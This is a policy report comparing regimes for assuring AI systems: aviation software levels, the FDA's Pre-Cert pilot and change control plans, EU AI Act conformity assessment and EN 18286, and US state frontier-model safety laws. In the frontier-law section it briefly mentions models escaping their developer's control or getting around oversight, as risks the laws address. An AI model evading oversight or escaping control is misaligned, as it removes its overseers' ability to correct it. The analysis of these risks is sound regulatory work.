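Rapita Systems lists a failure rate beside the upper levels, one in a billion for level A and one in ten million for level B. These are the rates per flight hour that authorities tolerate for the corresponding failures of aircraft systems, but a reader could easily mistake them for the reliability that the objectives produce. Moving from level B to level A adds two objectives and more independent checking, while the tolerable rate falls by a factor of 100. Nobody has shown that the extra work makes failures 100 times rarer, or rarer by any known factor. Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint about IEC 61508.

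Aviation authorities don't claim that it does. They use the levels to focus effort on the programs whose errors could do the most damage, and they rely on backup systems and pilots to stop an error from becoming a crash. Engineers also have good reason to think the objectives catch mistakes, as the alarm example shows.

The safety record of airliners is some evidence that the whole arrangement works. Suppose a fleet has flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 100 million hours. That bound is impressively low but still 30 times the target. The record also can't show how much the objectives contributed, because no airline flies comparable software built to fewer of them. The critics are right that the number of objectives doesn't predict a failure rate, but the objectives could still be useful.

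### The FDA's attempt to certify developers

The FDA normally reviews each medical device that carries more than a low risk before its maker can sell it. By 2017 the agency thought this suited software badly, because software developers change their products every few weeks or months, while hardware makers do so every few months or years. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification Pilot Program (Pre-Cert) to find out whether it could review the company first and the product more lightly. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019).

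FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the working model for the pilot, covered "software as a medical device", meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. An "excellence appraisal" would judge a company on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", meaning looking for problems before they caused harm. Appraisers would examine twelve areas, including leadership, risk management, change control and outsourced work.

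The appraisal differed from an ISO audit, and the FDA wrote in its working model that it was "not intended to serve as an audit". Each company chose which business unit the FDA would appraise and which of its own measurements best showed excellence. A company might, for example, count the old bugs that reappeared after updates or the complaints that followed a new feature. In a mid-2019 update, the FDA reported that appraisals took three to four days. Each appraisal team included experts in software, clinical medicine, product review, compliance and business operations, who talked to staff and asked them to show how they used the measurements.

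A company that passed would receive level 1 if it had little or no record of making medical products, and level 2 if it had a proven record. The FDA proposed to use this level and the product's risk to decide when a company needed a review. Every company would still need one before selling software that diagnoses or treats critical conditions, but no company would need one for a minor update. The triage model would fall into the second-highest of four risk types, because it guides the care of critically ill patients without diagnosing them. Only a level 2 company could have made major changes to it without a review.

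The remaining reviews would be lighter. The FDA argued that many documents in an ordinary application serve as indirect evidence of a well-run development process. If appraisers had already examined the process, reviewers could skip those documents and concentrate on clinical data, cybersecurity, the hazard analysis and a demonstration of the product. This is a good argument for not rereading the same procedures for each of a company's products, but it doesn't justify the exemptions, under which reviewers would have seen no clinical data before the product went on sale.

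Medtech Insight's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* (2019) reported a critic's concern that the FDA's precertification program might give some companies an unfair advantage. FDA Law Blog's *Updates to FDA's Software Pre-Certification Program* noted that the model didn't cover what would happen to a company's precertification if an ordinary inspection found faults in its quality system.

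### What the pilot tested and found

The FDA ran two tests. In the retrospective test, staff wrote a mock appraisal summary based on their visits to the nine companies and on public comments. They combined it with extracts from applications the agency had already reviewed, and asked experienced reviewers whether they could reach a decision from this smaller package. The reviewers generally said they could, and in mid-2019 the FDA considered the approach feasible.

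The mock summary didn't come from a real appraisal of the company behind each product, so the test couldn't show whether good appraisals went with good products. Reviewers also said only whether they could decide, so the test didn't measure whether they would decide correctly.

In the prospective test, the FDA planned to review new products twice, once in the normal way and once with the lighter package, and compare the decisions. Only the normal review would count. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), says that few devices were available for this test, and it does not compare the two sets of decisions.

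The report still has some useful findings about appraisals. The FDA learned more from measurements of how well a process worked over time than from the written procedures. It collected 250 such measurements and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad update). It saw differences between companies that followed their procedures, companies that also monitored the results, and companies that could point to specific improvements they had made in response.

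The first appraisals had no fixed criteria because the FDA didn't want to constrain the method too early. Their conclusions were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Medium-length summaries were the least useful and raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers wanted either a simple statement that the company had passed or a full report.

The FDA concluded that appraisals could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it needed to do more work to determine which ones an appraisal alone would cover. But it thought appraisals could shorten the remaining reviews.

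The pilot also assumed that rigorous and consistent processes produce safe and effective software. It couldn't test this assumption because it had nine volunteer companies and no comparison group. The FDA observed that the companies relied on measurements associated with high-quality products, but it didn't report whether companies with better appraisals had fewer malfunctions or injured fewer patients.

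### Why the FDA asked for new powers

The FDA concluded that it couldn't put the program into practice under existing law, and that Congress would have to change the law. It met several legal obstacles:

- **Few participants.** Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons. The FDA therefore limited the pilot to nine companies.
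- **Voluntary information.** The agency couldn't make companies provide anything that the law didn't already require. They volunteered a lot, but in such different forms that the FDA struggled to develop a consistent method.
- **Rules that spread.** The FDA used the De Novo pathway, a route to market for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. When it approves a device this way, it writes "special controls" for that kind of device, and other companies can then sell equivalent products under the same controls. Any conditions that it wrote for a pilot company would therefore have applied to competitors that it had never appraised.

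Congress created the basic system in 1976, when a device was usually a physical object, and the FDA described the system's categories as rigid. New powers would have let the agency run a larger and better test. They wouldn't have changed its finding that reviewers still need to check each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity, because that was a judgement about evidence, not the law.

### Approving an update procedure in advance

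In April 2019 the FDA proposed a narrower idea. A company applying to sell an AI-enabled device could include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the company will test them. If the agency approves the plan with the device, the company can make those updates without applying again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, three months after Pre-Cert ended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the reason for these plans is that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, but developers expect to keep changing AI.

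FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition, keeps them. For the triage model, they might look like this:

- **Description of modifications.** The company will retrain the model once a year on recent patients, including patients from new hospitals. It won't extend the model to children, since a new group of patients would probably need a new application.
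- **Modification protocol.** The company explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release updates. It keeps test patients separate from training patients and takes them from different hospitals. A new version must still pass the performance-based test for the top two urgency bands. If it fails, the hospitals keep the old version.
- **Impact assessment.** The company sets out the benefits and risks of the changes. A retrained model might improve on average and get worse for elderly patients, for example, so the company adds a separate pass mark for them.

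The plan has legal force once the FDA approves it. If the company makes an update that the plan covers and follows the protocol, it records the change in its quality system and tells users. If it retrains the model but skips the test, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales or seize the product. For the riskiest devices, which need full premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if the company's manufacturing methods and controls break the quality system rules. The management system is therefore a condition for approval, but it does not replace evidence about the product.

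The law also guards against gradual decline. Companies often get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one updated later under the plan.

How well a plan works depends on its tests, which the company runs itself. If the triage company uses the same 5,000 test patients every year and discards each version that fails, it will gradually select versions that happen to do well on those patients. A careful reviewer would ask for new test patients for each update. The FDA would have to notice the reuse when it reads the plan, because it doesn't review each update before release.

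Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* reports that the US, Canadian and British regulators have published five shared principles for predetermined change control plans for machine-learning devices. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says that the FDA's 2026 priorities include final guidance on these plans for medical devices generally.

Companies have been slower to use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Most makers of AI-enabled devices didn't use one between 2023 and 2025, according to a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, as reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, repeats another company's estimate that about a tenth of new AI clearances in 2025 included a plan, which fits the letter but is second-hand.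 The final guidance was issued only in December 2024, so use may grow. Some companies may also find it hard to predict what they will want to change in two years.

That difficulty would be much greater for a developer of general-purpose models. It could write a plan for updating a narrow component such as a content filter, but it could hardly write one for its next flagship model, which may have unplanned abilities that the approved tests don't measure.

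## Quality management and conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The FDA appraised developers in the hope of reviewing their products less, whereas the EU AI Act requires both a quality management system and a product that meets the law. Both duties fall on the provider, the firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. For most systems, the provider also checks its own compliance.

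These duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and police work. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment. The triage model qualifies on both grounds, because Annex III names systems for triaging emergency patients, and software that guides the care of individual patients is normally a medical device. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

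No provider has yet had to comply with the Act's high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, as Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service by the relevant date fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore still be using a triage model in 2032 that nobody has assessed under the Act.

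### Process duties and product duties

| Articles | What the provider must do | What the duty governs | How precise it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Run a risk management system throughout the system's life | Process | Lists the steps but doesn't define acceptable risk |
| 10 | Manage data properly and use relevant, representative data | Process and data | Lists practices but gives no measure of "representative" |
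| 11, 18 | Write technical documentation and keep it for ten years | Process | Annex IV lists the contents in detail |
| 12–14 | Build in logging and human oversight, and inform users | System | Names functions but mostly sets no performance level |
| 15 | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | System | Requires "appropriate" levels, without numbers |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Process | Lists thirteen topics and leaves the procedures to the firm |
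| 72, 73 | Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Process | Sets exact deadlines for reports |

Article 9 resembles the meat rule. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also take account of what it learns after the sale. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who decides this. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance. The triage company must therefore set a pass mark, but it can choose whether the model has to put 98 per cent of the sickest patients in the top two urgency bands or only 90 per cent.

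Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of the system itself. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity includes resisting people who poison the training data or craft inputs that cause mistakes. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a hospital can compare that figure with the model's results on its own patients. But a performance-based rule normally sets the result a system must achieve, and here the provider chooses it.

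The EU's general template for product laws, Decision 768/2008, recommends wording essential requirements "precisely enough to create legally binding obligations". Article 15's requirement of appropriate accuracy is probably precise enough to enforce against a triage model that missed half of all heart attacks. It would be much harder to enforce against one that missed 3 per cent, because nobody has decided whether that rate is appropriate. Legislators had a good reason not to set a single threshold for both triage and CV screening, but they could have set one for each use.

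The exact numbers in these articles mostly concern administrative duties. For example, a provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

Article 17 combines the separate duties into a management system. Its thirteen topics include design control, testing, data management, incident reporting, staff responsibilities and the risk management system from Article 9. Firms can scale the effort to their size. The Act originally let only microenterprises use a simplified system, and the Omnibus extends that to all small and medium-sized firms.

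### The two assessment procedures

Before it sells a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets the law. Article 43 provides for two procedures. Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider does the following:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
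3. It verifies that the development process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. No outsider has to review the system or its technical documentation before the sale, although authorities can demand the documentation later.

Annex VII brings in a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products:

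1. The provider submits the documentation of its quality management system and the technical documentation for each AI system it covers.
2. The notified body decides whether the management system meets Article 17 and gives its reasons.
3. It examines each system's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
4. If the system complies, the body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for Annex III systems.
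5. It audits the provider periodically, and the provider must tell it about planned changes to the management system and about changes to the AI system that could affect compliance.

The notified body starts with the provider's own test results and can ask for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself; otherwise it doesn't have to run the model. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and it makes a reasoned request. During later audits it may also test systems it has already certified. So the notified body could test the triage company's model on patient data from another hospital, but it would first have to find a reason in the company's documents or data to distrust the company's test set.

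| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Annex VI |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or VII, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | Annex VII |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added |

Biometrics here includes systems such as face recognition and emotion recognition. Harmonised standards are European standards that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts if suitable standards are missing. A public supervisor takes the notified body's place for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

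The Omnibus clarifies that a system covered by both Annex III and product law follows the product law's conformity assessment procedure. The triage model is therefore assessed by a notified body for medical devices, which also has the Annex VII powers over data, tests and the model. Annex III lists hiring software too, but its provider does the conformity assessment itself.

Regulated products that contain high-risk AI don't always need an outside assessment. If a product law lets manufacturers follow harmonised standards and assess themselves, they keep that option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they also apply standards covering the AI requirements. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the Commission closed a possible loophole, so a manufacturer that chooses self-assessment can't then claim that its product is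 no longer high-risk.

The Omnibus also lets notified bodies under existing product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions, without a separate designation under the Act. This period ends in January 2028, six months before the duties for these products begin, so it mainly helps providers that apply early.

### Type examination and full quality assurance

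Decision 768/2008 lists assessment procedures, called modules, for legislators to choose from when they write a product law. It replaced a 1993 decision with the same purpose. Choosing among the modules involves deciding between regulating a product and regulating its maker.

Under type examination (Module B) of a gas boiler, for example, a notified body typically examines the design, tests a specimen and certifies the type. Testing one specimen doesn't prove that later boilers will be good, so another module covers production, for example by having the body audit the factory or inspect finished boilers. Under full quality assurance (Module H), the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for design, production and final testing, and doesn't have to test any boilers. A stricter version, Module H1, adds an examination of each design.

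Annex VI of the AI Act resembles Module A of Decision 768/2008, in which the manufacturer checks its own compliance. Annex VII is closest to Module H1. The Decision advises legislators who require a notified body to consider letting manufacturers choose between quality assurance and product certification, but the AI Act offers no type examination of its own.

Type examination would suit AI in that every copy of a model file is identical, so there is no production line to check. But each update may be a new type. A company that updates its software every month would need up to twelve examinations a year, whereas an approved quality management system can cover the work between versions. The Act also exempts from reassessment any changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, as the FDA's change control plans do. The triage company, however, retrains its model only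 once a year, so an annual type examination would be affordable. It would also guarantee that an outsider had run the model at least once before hospitals relied on it.

### What EN 18286 requires

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers the quality management system in Article 17 and is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as intended mainly for organisations that provide high-risk systems in any sector.

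The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as a set of characteristics "that fulfils regulatory requirements", leaving out the customer expectations that ISO 9001 includes. Under the draft, a triage model that illegally ranks women with heart attacks lower than men has a quality problem even if no hospital complains. Nurses' complaints that the triage screen is ugly point to a quality problem under ISO 9001 but usually not under the draft.

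The draft's requirements follow an AI system from its conception to its retirement. For the triage model, they would work roughly like this:

- **Purpose.** The company states what the model is for, such as ranking adults who arrive at an emergency room.
- **Requirements.** It translates the law into requirements that are complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with each other. "Appropriate accuracy" might become the 98 per cent rule for the top two bands.
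- **Verification.** It writes a reproducible test plan with limits for accepting the results, and records what happened.
- **Validation.** Before the sale, it shows that the model suits its purpose when hospitals follow the instructions. Unlike process validation, this gives evidence about the model itself.
- **Data and suppliers.** It controls data from acquisition to disposal, and checks data, software and services that it buys. It remains responsible for work that it outsources.
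- **Changes.** It reviews both intended and unintended changes. For planned updates, it can document the tests, the limits and the combined effect of several updates.
- **After the sale.** It monitors the model until hospitals stop using it. If an investigation into a serious incident finds the management system inadequate, the company must review the system.

Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons why the EU didn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard didn't fully match the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets providers leave out controls, which a standard that implements legal duties can't allow.

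*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, points out that the draft is organised around the conformity of each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is organised around the company. An auditor should be able to trace a legal requirement to a technical requirement, a test and a result for a particular version of the model. This is closer to the traceability that aviation authorities expect, although the trace still can't go inside the neural network. Like Article 9, the draft lets the provider set the pass mark, as long as the provider documents it, justifies it under its risk management system and tests against it.

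### How far the presumption of conformity reaches

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that thinks the provider broke the law then has to rebut that presumption. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

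It is less clear what the citation allows a provider to presume. For high-risk systems, Article 40 as enacted in 2024 applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which the Commission's standardisation request describes as those in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, with the obligations of providers. Read literally, Article 40 therefore gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17, even to a provider that follows EN 18286 perfectly.

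CMS nevertheless expects the standard to create a presumption for the parts of the Act that it covers, and the draft has an annex that maps its clauses to Article 17. Smith writes only that it will "hopefully" do so. A recital in the Omnibus, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, refers to standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations", which is wide enough to include Article 17. The Commission also requested and cited this standard, which would be strange if the citation had no effect. An authority would probably struggle to fault a provider that had followed the standard carefully, but a court would start with the wording of Article 40.

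Under either reading, EN 18286 gives no presumption that a product is accurate or secure. CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate standards for risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Until the Commission cites standards that cover the requirements for the system itself, or adopts common specifications, a provider of face recognition software can't use EN 18286 alone to avoid a notified body.

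### The case against self-assessment

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this structure in the Commission's proposal in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that the high-risk rules looked stricter than they were, because most providers would assess themselves against standards written by private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Only providers of biometric systems would need a notified body under the Act's own procedures, and they too could avoid one once harmonised standards existed. The final Act kept all these features.

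Defenders of the Act can reply that self-assessment is normal in EU product law. Makers of household electrical goods assess their own products, and authorities check products on the market. A provider that breaks its duties under the AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. Article 82 also lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

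This reply works better for kettles than for hiring software. Someone who gets an electric shock knows that something went wrong and probably knows which kettle caused it. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her, and can't see how it ranked anyone else. Coglianese and Lazer's first condition, that outsiders can't easily measure the harm, is a reason to make firms manage their risks, but also a reason not to rely on them to report whether they did it well.

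The Act's recitals give a more practical reason for limiting third-party assessment: certifiers had too little experience of AI outside product safety. They describe this limit as suitable for an initial phase, and Article 43 lets the Commission extend Annex VII to other Annex III uses later. A rushed assessment by an unqualified body might be worse than none, because buyers would trust the certificate. But the Omnibus has added more than a year to the preparation time, so this argument is weaker than it was in 2024. A sensible compromise would be to require assessment by notified bodies for a few uses in which mistakes are serious and hard to detect, such as decisions on asylum or welfare benefits, and see whether they find problems that the providers missed.

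### Standards bodies and value judgements

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the Act confuses whether experts judge a risk acceptable with whether people have reason to trust the system. Their *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) considers what happens when standards bodies have to make value judgments.

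The triage model shows why they can't avoid such questions. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 older patients have an emergency, and 20 of every 1,000 younger patients do. The model catches 90 per cent of the emergencies in each group and wrongly labels 10 per cent of the other patients urgent. Among older patients, it flags 90 real emergencies and 90 false ones, so an urgent label is right half the time. Among younger patients, it flags 18 real emergencies and 98 false ones, so the label is right about 16 per cent of the time. The company could make the label equally reliable for both groups, but only by making the error rates unequal. Engineers can calculate these figures, but they have no technical reason to prefer equal error rates to equally reliable labels, or the reverse.

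Laux and his colleagues describe three ways a standard could respond. It could settle the question for everyone, leave it open, or, as they prefer, require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that the people affected can see the choice and argue about it where the system is used.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 is partly consistent with their preferred option, because it requires tests and documents without setting the values. But it calls for documentation written for auditors and available to notified bodies and authorities, not the public. Its guidance on consulting affected people is also not binding. A patient group could therefore struggle to learn which kind of equality the triage company chose.

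Supporters of the process can point to several safeguards. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, during an inquiry into the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting, that it reviews each harmonised standard before citing it. Decision 768/2008 envisages objections from member states, and the Commission can refuse to publish a standard. Standards are also voluntary, so a provider may use another method if it can justify that choice. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, welcomed EN 18286 in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and said its experts had contributed from the beginning. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in the committee, including trade unions and a network of equality bodies.

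These safeguards do protect against a badly drafted or one-sided standard, but they do less about the problem that Laux and his colleagues raise. Liaison organisations can comment, but national standards bodies cast the votes. The Commission's review can establish that a standard covers the law's requirements, but the law doesn't define an acceptable risk. If the standards on risk and accuracy also leave the limit on risk to providers, a company that bears only part of the cost of an accident will set it. Parliament and the member states could instead set limits for the most dangerous uses, or have the Commission set them through common specifications, which would at least make an elected or publicly accountable body responsible for the limits.

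## Laws that hold frontier developers to their own safety plans

In the EU, legislators set the duties of providers of high-risk AI systems, though providers can choose the thresholds their systems must meet. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, by contrast, write many of their own duties. Under new laws in California, New York and Illinois, such a company must publish a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, and the state can fine it for breaking the plan. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models works similarly, but a public authority can also question whether the plan is good enough.

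### How the mechanism works

A developer goes through roughly the same steps under all four sets of rules:

1. It writes a safety framework.
2. It publishes the framework or gives it to a public authority.
3. It follows the framework and reviews it at least once a year.
4. It reports its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and reports serious incidents.
5. It answers to a public authority if it breaks these duties.

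Suppose a company voluntarily promises not to release a model with advanced knowledge of biology until two outside teams have each spent 100 hours trying, and failing, to get dangerous instructions out of it. Once that promise is in its safety framework, the company breaks California law if it releases the model after only one team has tested it, even if the model is harmless. A rival that promised to use only one team can lawfully do the same.

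California's SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group, and SB 53 follows its recommendations. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and noted that the maximum penalty had dropped from $10 million to $1 million.

New York made a similar retreat. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March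 2026 removed the ban and brought the act into line with California's law. Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in July 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | July 2025; the Commission's powers under the AI Act began in August 2026 |
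| **Who writes a plan** | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| **What the plan covers** | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it handles the same topics | Same as California | Risk tiers, limits on acceptable risk, safeguards, forecasts |
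| **Who checks** | No routine checker | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A private auditor, every year | The Commission's AI Office |
| **Can the authority challenge the plan's quality?** | Only if it leaves out a topic | Also if it lacks detail | Only if it leaves out a topic | Yes |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |

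### Which companies have to write a plan

The state laws define a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must have a framework. The others must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

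The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the Californian text, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition would exclude a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed a thousand people in separate incidents.

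The EU's rules apply to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, for which the AI Act sets a lower computing threshold of 10^25 operations. The drafters of the safety chapter wrote, in a statement among the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

Signing the code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta isn't on the list, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw its signature at any time. But Article 55 of the AI Act still requires a company that withdraws to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it has to show that it complies in some other way.

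### What the plan must contain

The three states use the same ten topics. The developer must describe how it:

- uses national and international standards and industry best practice;
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them;
- applies safeguards based on those tests;
- reviews the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
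- updates the framework;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure that its staff carry out the plan;
- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires developers to address these topics but doesn't set standards for them. A developer could set its threshold at the point where a model helps a novice complete nine of ten steps towards a weapon, even if every other company acts at four. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no grounds to object to that threshold. He could object if the framework had no threshold, because the penalty clause covers a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document".

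New York may be able to require more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law. The office could probably define how much detail is enough. It would have a weaker case for setting the threshold at four steps, because the Act's examples of further requirements all concern reporting, publication and sharing information.

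The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further, committing signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework. They must define tiers of risk, justify the level of risk they accept, and describe the safeguards that a model in each tier would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Honest estimates would give the AI Office some warning.

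Before it puts a model on the market, a signatory identifies and analyses the systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. After release, it reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident warrants it. The review has to cover whether the framework is adequate for the risks and whether the signatory has followed it. The signatory sends the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of adopting or updating it.

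The AI Office could therefore tell a company that nine steps is too many. But the company still proposes the limit and writes the justification, and "state of the art" depends partly on what a handful of companies do. If they all relaxed their frameworks together, each could cite the others to justify its own. The AI Office would then have to rely on research from outside the industry, or on the Act's requirement that companies mitigate systemic risk.

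### Who checks that the developer follows it

California assigns nobody to read the frameworks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of models. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and he would probably learn of a violation from published documents or an employee.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly presents this channel as an Illinois improvement on California's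 law. The firm is right that New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, a serious gap because only insiders can see most departures from a developer's framework.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor needs access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and reports mainly on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material deviations, and how well its internal controls work, a task also listed in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

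An audit is better than waiting for a whistleblower. If the company in the earlier example used only one outside team, the auditor would see one report where the framework requires two. But the auditor has no duty to ask whether two teams or 100 hours were enough. The Act calls for recommendations on improving compliance with the framework, not on improving the framework itself.

The arrangement also has some practical weaknesses:

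- The developer chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so a strict auditor may lose a client even though its fee doesn't depend on the result.
- The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid notes and copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but they make it harder to check a long chain of evidence.
- The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days, and the Act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency agency a right only to the redacted version.

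Two Californian bills from 2025 would have regulated those who certify or audit AI. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar opt-in certification scheme. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

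AB 1405 would complement the Illinois law because a public register of auditors and complaints about them would help people notice an auditor who approves everything. SB 813 is riskier because a company paying for protection from lawsuits wants the least demanding certifier it can find, and an injured person would then lose their case because of a weak certificate.

### How much a violation costs

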